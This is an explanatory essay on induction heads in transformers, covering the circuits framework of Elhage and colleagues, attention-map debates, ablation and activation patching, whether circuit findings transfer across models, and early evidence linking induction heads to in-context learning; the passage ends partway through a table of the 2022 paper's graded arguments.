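# Induction heads and circuit discovery: what interpretability tools found in transformers, and how far the findings transfer

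## What an induction head does, and what is in dispute

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, that completes repetitions. If a text contains word A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analyzing transformers with only one or two layers. A few months later, much the same group argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which is roughly a model's ability to use what is in its prompt.

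The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Elhage and colleagues hoped it would help explain safety problems in existing models and perhaps anticipate problems in future ones. The findings can do this only if they apply to models beyond those studied. A two-layer transformer is of little interest in itself, and GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 96 layers. The dispute is over whether the findings about induction heads hold for transformers in general or only for the models that researchers examined.

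### How a transformer predicts text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it does this at each position in the text, not only at the end. To produce a longer passage, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

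Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. The loss for a single token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and 0.69 nats if it was one half. It is 10.8 nats if the model gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens, the vocabulary in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan and colleagues usually average the loss over all the tokens in a text, but they sometimes report it for a single position, and one of the two measures of in-context learning came from reporting it that way.

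The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text carries such a vector through the network, and interpretability researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel, since later layers can read what earlier layers added and the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

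Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information from one position to another, and the MLP block processes each position separately. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analysed, in part because they had had much less success understanding them, and they acknowledge that this is a large omission.

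The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what would count as a match, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is what the position passes on if a match occurs. For position i the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j up to and including i (later positions are off limits), and softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1:

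A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m≤i exp(q_i · k_m)

Scores of 4, 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. "Attending" to a token just means giving it a large weight in this average.

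An attention head's computation has two parts, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit uses queries and keys to determine where the head attends, and the OV circuit uses values and W_O to determine what the head writes as a result. Much of the later work relies on this separation.

### The induction rule

Researchers write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. One of the texts on which Elhage and colleagues display their heads is the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which repeats the surname Dursley. The name is rare in ordinary English, so a model may well split it into several tokens, such as "D", "urs" and "ley". The first "D" could begin almost any word starting with that letter. When "D" appears again, an induction head attends to the "urs" that followed the earlier "D" and raises the logit for "urs". One step later it does the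 same for "ley". To do this, it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position which token came before it.

The rule does not depend on what A and B are. A model that gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack" has stored a fact about English, whereas an induction head will complete an invented name that has occurred only once. The same rule also lets it repeat whole passages. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat", one token at a time.

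In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by this indifference to content. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In ordinary prose, a head could find the right word merely by attending to words that would plausibly come next, but random tokens remove that cue because none is more plausible than another. Real heads meet the definition to varying degrees, though Olsson and colleagues report a clear subset that does so far more than chance would allow.

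People often measure only the attention half of the definition. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and record how much attention a head pays, at each token of the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. They average this over 1,000 such sequences and normalise it to get a score between 0 and 1, called the prefix-matching score or induction score. A head could in principle score close to 1 without making the token it attends to a more likely prediction, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the head meets the definition.

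### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model uses information in the prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. Two groups of researchers have measured it in similar-sounding ways that are not interchangeable.

Few-shot accuracy comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Each prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and ends with a new case for the model to complete. The accuracy is the share of these prompts that the model completes correctly. Brown and colleagues typically gave 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

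Token-loss difference measures how much easier text becomes for a model to predict as it goes on. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that conditioning on more of the past never increases the entropy of the next token, that is, the uncertainty that remains about it. An ideal predictor therefore never does worse on average with more context, but how much of the available gain a real model captures has to be measured. Olsson and colleagues take the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Yin and Steinhardt, who supply the name, flip the sign so that a larger value means more use of context. If a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, their version gives 0.4 nats, which means the model typically assigns the true token about one and a half times as much probability late in the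 text as early on. The positions are somewhat arbitrary, as Olsson and colleagues admit, but their texts were 512 tokens long, and by the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear.

Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. However, it does not isolate any particular behaviour, and Demidov and Goswami (2024), in the teaching page *Induction*, object that it is hard to interpret for concrete tasks. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, also use "in-context learning" to mean context-dependent loss reduction, while Yin and Steinhardt reserve the term for few-shot performance.

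A model could improve on one measure and not the other. A long news article keeps repeating the same names, so a model that gets better at copying them will predict the 500th token better across thousands of articles. But literal copying cannot complete a prompt that gives the pairs hot–cold and tall–short, followed by "early", because the answer, "late", appears nowhere in the prompt. Conversely, a model could become excellent at completing lists of antonyms while its average loss on ordinary documents hardly moved, because such lists make up a tiny part of ordinary text. The token-loss difference also stays the same if a model improves by the same amount at the 50th and the 500th token, however many more questions it now answers correctly.

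### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. (The "QK circuit" of a single head is a narrower use of the word.) Researchers differ on whether the set must be as small as possible. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes circuits as minimal subgraphs, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that they and many others claim only to have found a set that is sufficient for the behaviour.

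Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the network's behavior changes. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero or, since zero has no special meaning inside the network, to its average over many texts. The method is imprecise. If a component helps to register that a sentence is in English, removing it may spoil an answer about Rome even though the component has nothing to do with Rome.

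Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of the saved vectors copied in. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that vector carried information about the landmark. The comparison does not test for anything the two prompts have in common.

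Patching a component's activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it. If either of two heads can do a job, disabling one may change nothing, so an experimenter who only disables them one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters. These results hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

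### Four ways a finding could transfer

Researchers seem to have found the induction head by inspecting trained models rather than by deducing it from a prior theory, though this is open to argument because Elhage and colleagues also had a mathematical framework. It is harder to say what such a finding is good for outside the model it came from. Transfer could mean several things here, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the rest.

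The simplest claim of transfer is that the same component appears in other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, shows that "same" can mean several things. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. He suggests that components might correspond by meeting the same functional definition, sitting at a similar depth, emerging at a similar point in training, connecting to other components in the same way, or occupying a similar region of weight space. Universality, the claim that different models trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits, is a much stronger claim under some of these criteria than others. Trott considers induction heads a particularly promising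 candidate for universality.

A finding can also explain more behaviour than it was defined on. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads narrowly, by how they copy random tokens, so that they could then ask whether the same heads do more than copy. They propose that the heads also follow a fuzzy rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. If A\* and A are the same word in two languages, a head that follows this rule translates word by word. Had they defined induction heads as whatever produces in-context learning, the claim that these heads produce it would have been true by definition. The same issue arises on a smaller scale within one model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* examines whether a model that handles a familiar task in an unfamiliar prompt format uses the same components, the same components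 in a different way, or different ones.

Predicting an attention pattern is a stronger test of a hypothesis than explaining one after looking at it. Elhage and colleagues concede that patterns on one well-known paragraph cannot inspire much confidence, but their hypothesis also implied a prediction that could have failed. If the heads match the current token and then shift forward by one, they should also do so on random tokens repeated three times, an input quite unlike the model's training text. More ambitious predictions would concern models that nobody has trained yet, or when in training the heads will form.

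Finally, a finding could guide design or intervention. An engineer might alter an architecture, select training data or edit a trained model because of what induction heads do. It is difficult to show that the finding was responsible for the result, since a design can succeed for reasons unrelated to the finding that inspired it, and someone might have reached the same design by trial and error. A head could also recur in every transformer without giving engineers a reason to change what they build, so the other kinds of transfer don't imply this one.

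A finding that does none of these things is a model-specific description. Trott notes that a map of one model's circuit may be enough if the aim is to characterise that model, and an accurate map of a model with millions of users would be worth having. But it would go out of date with the model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) still lists generalisation across tasks, scale and model families as a central challenge for the field, and observes that direct circuit analysis of large models remains resource-intensive and often partial. If circuits do not carry over, researchers must repeat that work for every new model.

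## 2019 to 2021: From reading attention maps to finding the induction head

Researchers first studied attention heads by looking at where they attended. Attention patterns are easy to extract from a trained model and seem easy to read, since each entry is the weight that one token gives to another. Llion Jones published a visualisation of transformer attention in 2017, the year the architecture appeared. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, extended it into an open-source viewer that could show a single head, a whole model or individual neurons. He tried it on GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, and on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

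In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined BERT's heads more systematically. Some heads attended to the delimiter tokens that separate stretches of text, some to a position at a fixed distance from the current token, and some spread their attention over the whole sentence. Heads in the same layer often behaved alike. A few picked out, with high accuracy, the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns, the objects of prepositions, or other mentions of the same person or thing. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the attention weights and recovered a good deal of syntax from them.

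These regularities were real, and BERT had learned them without anyone building them in. But a search based on linguistic categories was unlikely to find an induction head, because no grammar has a category for "the token that followed the previous occurrence of this one".

### Whether attention explains anything

Researchers already disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, and found that the two were frequently uncorrelated. They also found very different sets of attention weights that gave equivalent predictions, which makes it hard to see how a model's attention could be the reason for its answer.

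Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must consider the whole model, not just the attention weights. They proposed four tests: comparing learned weights with uniform ones, measuring how much the weights vary between training runs, using frozen weights in a simpler diagnostic model, and training a complete model to produce misleading weights. The training did produce misleading weights, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic model, which suggests that the original weights carried information the misleading ones lacked. Their experiments used recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, so neither side's results settle much about transformers.

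*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that there is no obvious reason to prefer attention for ranking input tokens by their importance to a prediction, since input saliency methods exist for exactly that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate over attention as unlikely to be resolved soon.

Settling which input tokens were important would not have explained how a model works, because even a faithful ranking of tokens leaves out the steps by which the model used them.

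### What a map leaves out

One head in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model, illustrates the problem. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) uses head 11 of layer 4 to show what an attention viewer can display, and notes that the head attends mainly to the previous token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which calls the same head 4.11, found that on sentences in which a name occurs twice, its output feeds into the keys of induction heads in later layers. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such connection, from 4.11 to head 5.5. The 2019 description was accurate, but it did not show that later heads depended on this one.

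An attention map also doesn't show what the head writes. Heads with identical attention patterns could copy the attended token, suppress it or move unrelated information. A head can also give a position a large weight but move little from it, because heads often attend to a default position when nothing relevant is present, and the value vector there tends to be small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, an adjustment that Kobayashi and colleagues had also recently introduced. The result shows the size of the vector being moved, but not what it contains.

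The token labels on an attention map can also mislead, because after the first layer the vector at each position no longer represents only its own token. A head that attends to "Bond" may be picking up the information that "James" came just before.

### Reading weights in vision models

Researchers working on image classifiers had meanwhile begun to read the weights themselves. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues started the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every place in an image. After finding neurons that respond to curves, they could see from the grid connecting one curve detector to another that the first excites the second where the two lie along the same tangent. The weights are much easier to understand as a five-by-five grid than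 as a list of 25 numbers.

The thread also proposed universality as a speculative claim, supported by features such as curve detectors that appeared in several image models.

Olah went on to lead the transformer project at Anthropic, where the method needed rethinking. In a vision network, the activation function gives researchers some reason to treat each neuron as a unit. The residual stream has no such natural units, because one could rotate all its vectors, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. The 37th number in the vector therefore need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues instead multiplied matrices together until the product's input and output each had a meaning, such as a token, an attention weight or a logit.

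### A transformer as a sum

They began with models that had no MLP blocks and at most two attention layers, typically with 12 heads per layer. They also left out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), reasoning that neighbouring weights can mostly absorb them.

Engineers usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. If one cuts that matrix into a block for each head, the same calculation becomes a sum in which every head adds its own output to the residual stream. Write x_i for the vector at position i and A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j. One head then adds

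Σ_j A_ij · W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

and its weights A_ij come from applying softmax to the scores

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The paper treats W_Q and W_K as a single product. Neel Nanda, one of its lead authors, explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that only the product matters, since doubling W_K and halving W_Q changes nothing. The same is true of W_V and the output matrix, W_O. Keeping these two products separate also means that every position attending to a given token receives the same information from it, and only the amount varies.

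Because each layer adds its output to the stream, multiplying a later layer's input matrix by an earlier layer's output matrix gives the effective connection between them, even if many layers lie between. In models like these, a head reads from and writes to only about 64 of the stream's hundreds of dimensions, so two heads can easily operate without interacting. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component removes it.

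A model with no layers can only turn the current token into logits for the next one. It computes W_U W_E t_i, where t_i is a vector with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else, W_E is the matrix that embeds tokens, and W_U is the matrix that produces logits. Training pushes the model towards bigram statistics, which measure how often one token follows another.

Adding one layer of attention and multiplying out the product gives

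logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j.

Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion. The first term is the direct path, which depends only on the current token. Each attention head h adds one more term. If one runs the model once, records the attention patterns and holds them fixed on a second run, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns.

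Each head now amounts to two enormous tables. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives a score to every pair of current token and earlier token, and W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect of each earlier token, once attended to, on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. Together they encode what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more or less likely. (The softmax complicates this a little, since the weight on a token also depends on what else is in the text.)

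The largest entries in the tables often involved copying. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) gives the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can learn to attend to common surnames after "Doctor", and to make "Smith" more likely when it attends to "Smith". It could not do this with an invented surname such as "Gigamuru", because it has learned nothing about that name.

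The two tables also account for a peculiar kind of mistake. Attending from "in" back to "keep" should make "mind" more likely, and attending from "at" back to "keep" should make "bay" more likely. But the attention table doesn't involve the next token and the output table doesn't involve the current one, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables. I think this is better evidence for the algebra than the copying examples, because the errors follow from how the model factors the problem and would otherwise look senseless.

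They thought the algorithm was no longer a mystery, but that the whole model, like a large database, was too big for a person to hold in mind.

### Why one layer is not enough

Induction requires a head to attend to a token because of what came before it. A head in the first layer lacks that information, because the vector at each position contains only that position's own token and, in some models, its position number. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that in the sequence A B … A, B and the second A initially share no information.

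For example, in the sequence K R M S K, the induction rule predicts R, because R followed the earlier K. In M R K S K, it predicts S. The final K, the R and the S are at the same positions in both sequences, so a first-layer head computes the same score for R in both, and the same score for S. The ratio between its weights on R and S is exp(score of R − score of S), so the ratio is also the same in both. The head therefore cannot favour R in the first sequence and S in the second, however it is trained.

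This rules out a standard single head. A whole layer could in principle combine many heads to do it, though theorists have since proved limits on that as well. Elhage and colleagues did find heads in one-layer models that come close in a special case. Their tokenizer had a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph". They could do this because the earlier token contained the whole name, so they could match on that token alone.

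### How heads combine

In a model with a second layer, heads in that layer can use the output of first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. In Q-composition an earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, in K-composition it affects the keys, and in V-composition it affects the values.

On AXRP, Nanda gave the example "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier layers might already have computed, at "of", that a city should come next, and at "Tower", that this is a famous European landmark and that it is in Paris. A later head could use the first fact in its query, the second in its key and the third in its value. Nanda suspected that real heads use all three to some degree.

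V-composition is the simplest of these mathematically. If one head moves information from position 1 to position 2 and another moves it on to position 3, the two behave like a single head with its own output matrix and an attention pattern that is the product of theirs. Two layers of 12 heads each contain 144 such "virtual" heads. To check whether these mattered in aggregate, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly, each time giving it head outputs saved from the run before. This limits how many heads information can pass through in succession. In the model they studied, the two-head paths had little effect on the loss. Because the patterns were frozen, the test did not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition.

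First-layer heads can change where a second-layer head attends through its queries or its keys. At each position, the second-layer head takes as input the sum of 13 parts, which are the token's embedding and the outputs of 12 first-layer heads. Its score for a pair of positions is therefore a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term compares the two tokens' embeddings, 12 involve a first-layer head only on the query side, 12 only on the key side, and 144 on both sides.

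Induction needs just one of the 12 key-side terms. Suppose first-layer head p always attends to the previous token. (In these models it can learn to do so because the position signals are sinusoidal, which makes a shift of one position equivalent to a rotation, and W_QK can perform the rotation.) For a later head h, the score between positions i and j then includes

t_iᵀ · W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^p W_E · t_{j−1}.

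The token on the right is the one at j − 1. If the matrix in the middle gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, head h will attend to any position preceded by a copy of the current token.

### The mechanism on four tokens

Take the sequence K R M K.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. It writes "preceded by K" at R, "preceded by R" at M and "preceded by M" at the last K.
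2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the last K that amounts to "preceded by K". Only the key at R matches.
3. Say the match scores 4 and each of the other three positions scores 0. Softmax gives R a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95, and each of the others about 0.017.
4. The OV circuit copies. If full attention to a token would raise its logit by 5, R's logit goes up by about 4.7 and M's by less than 0.1, which multiplies the odds of R over M by roughly 105.

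A score of 4 is enough only because the sequence is so short. With 511 non-matching positions instead of three, the same score would give R less than a tenth of the attention, and the head would need a score of about 9.2 to give R 0.95 again. When there was no match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The two-head mechanism allows a more specific answer to the old dispute about attention. Elhage and colleagues argue that one can take a head's attention pattern at face value when the head acts alone, and that composition makes such readings go wrong. In the example, the induction head attends to R and predicts R, so its pattern is informative. The previous-token head's pattern is just as clear, but anyone who took it at face value would miss the head's purpose.

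Gradient-based saliency methods can also fail here. The first K matters only because it makes the key at R match. Once softmax has put nearly all the weight on R, a small change in the score hardly alters the weight. The rate of change is A(1 − A), which is about 0.05 at the weight in the example and falls to 0.00014 if the match score is 10. A gradient method could then assign the first K almost no importance, although there would be no match without it.

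### Testing for copying and matching

A head's output table, W_U W_OV W_E, has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarize whether the head copies. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv, which means that M stretches or flips v but leaves it on the same line. If the output table has a positive eigenvalue, then some combination of tokens, when the head attends to it, raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, while a head that copies should have mostly positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

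The test takes little compute because multiplying the factors in the opposite order leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, which reduces a 50,000-by-50,000 problem to a 64-by-64 one.

It is not proof of copying. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the output table

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | −2 | 5 |

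The matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 3, both positive, yet attending to token 1 makes token 1 less likely. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and describe positive eigenvalues as a sign that a matrix copies "on average". They also tried other measures, such as how each token affects its own logit, and got similar results.

The theory requires an induction head's output table to copy tokens and the matrix in the key-side term above to match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. When the researchers plotted every head on these two measures, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

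They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term. I don't think it is, because they had selected on the size of the term, and a large term could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. The selection also didn't favour heads whose output tables copy. Together with the test on repeated random tokens, this result is good evidence that the two-head account is right for these small models.

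### A second way to do the same thing

Some models, including GPT-2, add a vector for each position number to the residual stream. This allows another route to induction, which Elhage and colleagues call "pointer arithmetic" and report seeing in GPT-2. It relies on Q-composition, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the steps. In the sequence K R M K, a first-layer head attends from the last K to the first because the tokens match, and copies the first K's position, 1, to the last K. The induction head uses this to build a query for the next position, 2, where it finds R and copies it.

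Elhage and colleagues' toy models add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys. This information never enters the residual stream, so heads cannot copy it from there.

Under both K-composition and pointer arithmetic, the induction head attends from the last K to R, so a map of that head would look the same. K-composition stores the crucial information at R before the second K arrives, whereas pointer arithmetic assembles it at the second K. An experimenter can therefore tell them apart by interfering with one position or the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* did this in GPT-2 small. Two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 2.2, had a clear effect through the induction heads' keys, but no heads were found to have a significant effect through the queries. This is evidence against pointer arithmetic on the prompts tested, in which a name repeats within a sentence, but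 other parts of the model could still use it.

The two routes may be one reason the definition of an induction head had to change. Olsson and colleagues admit that the 2021 paper was vague about the definition. It had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and it named the heads in that cluster. Once they defined induction heads by behaviour, a head using either mechanism qualified. Finding induction heads in a new model is therefore not by itself evidence that the model contains the same circuit.

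### How far the discovery was led by tools

The contribution statement in the 2021 paper credits Olah with discovering induction heads. According to a teaching page from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies neural networks, he first found them in a two-layer model. Nanda, who joined Anthropic after the discovery, told AXRP that he could not speak to its history. The paper does not describe how Olah first noticed the heads. It presents the measurements of composition before the attention patterns, but the discovery may not have happened in that order.

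Anthropic's interpretability team calls Garcon, an internal program, the crucial piece of infrastructure behind its analysis. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program works. A researcher attaches a "probe" to a named point inside a running model, and the probe can save the numbers there, change them or set them to zero. The program also gives access to the model's weights. It took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems. The team built it to run such experiments on models too large for a single computer, but came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work, partly because researchers could get a first plot much sooner when the model was already loaded.

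Elhage and Catherine Olsson built an internal website on top of Garcon where colleagues could edit text and see the activations and attention patterns change. The authors say this site was very important to the development of their thinking. For published diagrams, Olah wrote Anthropic's *PySvelte*, a library that connects Python, which researchers use to run models, to the web languages better suited to interactive graphics. It includes a version of the attention viewer that appears in the paper.

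*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* attributes its framework to conversations and empirical investigation over the preceding year, and parts of it clearly came from inspecting models. Elhage had found neurons that seemed to erase information from the residual stream, which helped suggest the picture of the stream as a communication channel. Olsson had characterised dozens of neurons and heads by hand.

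Most of the mathematics was not new, which seems to me the best reason to call the discovery tool-led. Elhage and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues had derived the same expansion into paths while studying what attention networks can express, but do not suggest that anyone had used it to predict induction heads. The equations permit 169 kinds of term in a second-layer score, and nothing in them indicates that training will settle on the kind that induction heads use.

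Researchers probably found the induction pattern by inspecting attention maps, then used algebra to work out the mechanism. Attention viewers alone had not been enough. Researchers had been able to look at GPT-2's attention since 2019, and a paper had even used one of its previous-token heads as an illustration. Algebra gave them a reason to connect two heads in different layers, an explanation of why one layer could not produce the pattern, and a prediction about the signs of eigenvalues that nobody could have read off an attention map.

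The tools also introduced an error. To find out which heads composed, the team calculated the size of the product of one head's W_QK or W_OV with another's W_OV, relative to the sizes of the separate matrices. Their library used a shortcut that reorders the factors, which is valid for computing eigenvalues but not for this measure of size. The faulty version happened to respond very strongly to an induction head drawing on a previous-token head, and it filtered out most other composition. As a result, the published diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and no other notable composition.

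The corrected diagram, added later, still shows the connection to the previous-token head. It also shows more composition than the original, including two induction heads that draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. On AXRP, Nanda said the claim that small two-layer models often use only K-composition from a single head was "probably just wrong". He still thought the simple circuit was correct and important, but not necessarily all that was going on.

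## 2022: The case that induction heads produce in-context learning

Elhage and colleagues explained their small models by multiplying out the weights, but this doesn't work for models with MLP blocks or more than a few layers. Each extra layer multiplies the number of paths through the network. MLP blocks are also nonlinear, so the logits no longer split into a sum of terms that a researcher can examine one at a time. Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain large models, so they used a different method, which they compare to neuroscience. Neuroscientists learn about part of a brain by watching it develop, studying patients who have injured it, and looking closely at a few neurons. Olsson and colleagues followed models through training, altered the architecture, removed heads, and looked for individual heads that did something more interesting than copying.

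"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads, following either the literal rule or the fuzzy one, carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper measures in-context learning by the token-loss difference. The researchers call their evidence "preliminary and indirect", and they published it partly because they expected a lot of interpretability evidence to be like this.

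According to the paper's contribution statement, the idea began when Chris Olah noticed a bump in the training loss curve of a two-layer model. He wondered which tokens' losses had changed most over the bump, and connected it to in-context learning. Nothing in the paper suggests that a theory had predicted the bump.

### Scoring heads by what they do

In a large model the eigenvalue tests of 2021 are much harder to apply, but anyone can feed it random tokens and record where its heads attend. The prefix-matching score does this. For a sequence of N random tokens that appears twice in a row, the score of head h is

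PM(h) = (1/N) · Σ A^h_{t, t−N+1}, summed over t = N+1, …, 2N

where A^h_{t, j} is the weight that position t gives to position j. In K R M K R M, N is 3. The second K is at position 4, so the formula picks out its attention to position 2, which holds R.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) give this form in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Olsson and colleagues used a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeated it four times after a start-of-text token. They averaged each score over ten such examples. In the fourth copy, each token has three earlier occurrences and so three correct places to attend. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), which follows the same procedure, sums the attention to all the correct places and then averages over positions. Olsson and colleagues describe a plain average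 of attention weights, but they must have done something similar, because a plain average could not exceed 0.5 and one of their heads scores 0.94.

(Readers who go to the paper should know that its wording sometimes has the head attending to the token before the match instead of the one after. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, states the rule correctly in a comment published with the paper.)

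The copying score measures how much a head's output promotes the token it attends to. The researchers convert the output into changes in the logits, subtract the mean and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the tokens that the head promotes. They then calculate the attended token's share of the total promotion across all the tokens in the sample, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the head promotes only the attended token.

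In the small attention-only models, where the researchers could also analyse the weights, both scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures. The researchers had no such check for large models.

### A weaker claim and a stronger one

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, each trained once. One group of small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks. The team trained these on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each. Six "full-scale" models, all with MLP blocks, ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models with a different training dataset or an altered architecture. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

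*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes six arguments and grades how well each one supports two claims. The weaker claim is that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and the stronger is that they contribute the majority of it. The table gives the paper's grades, with a dash where it claims no support.

| Argument | Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
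| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both appear at the same time in training | Some | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| | Majority | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Some | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| | Majority | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Some | Strong | Strong | – |
| | Majority | Strong | Medium | – |
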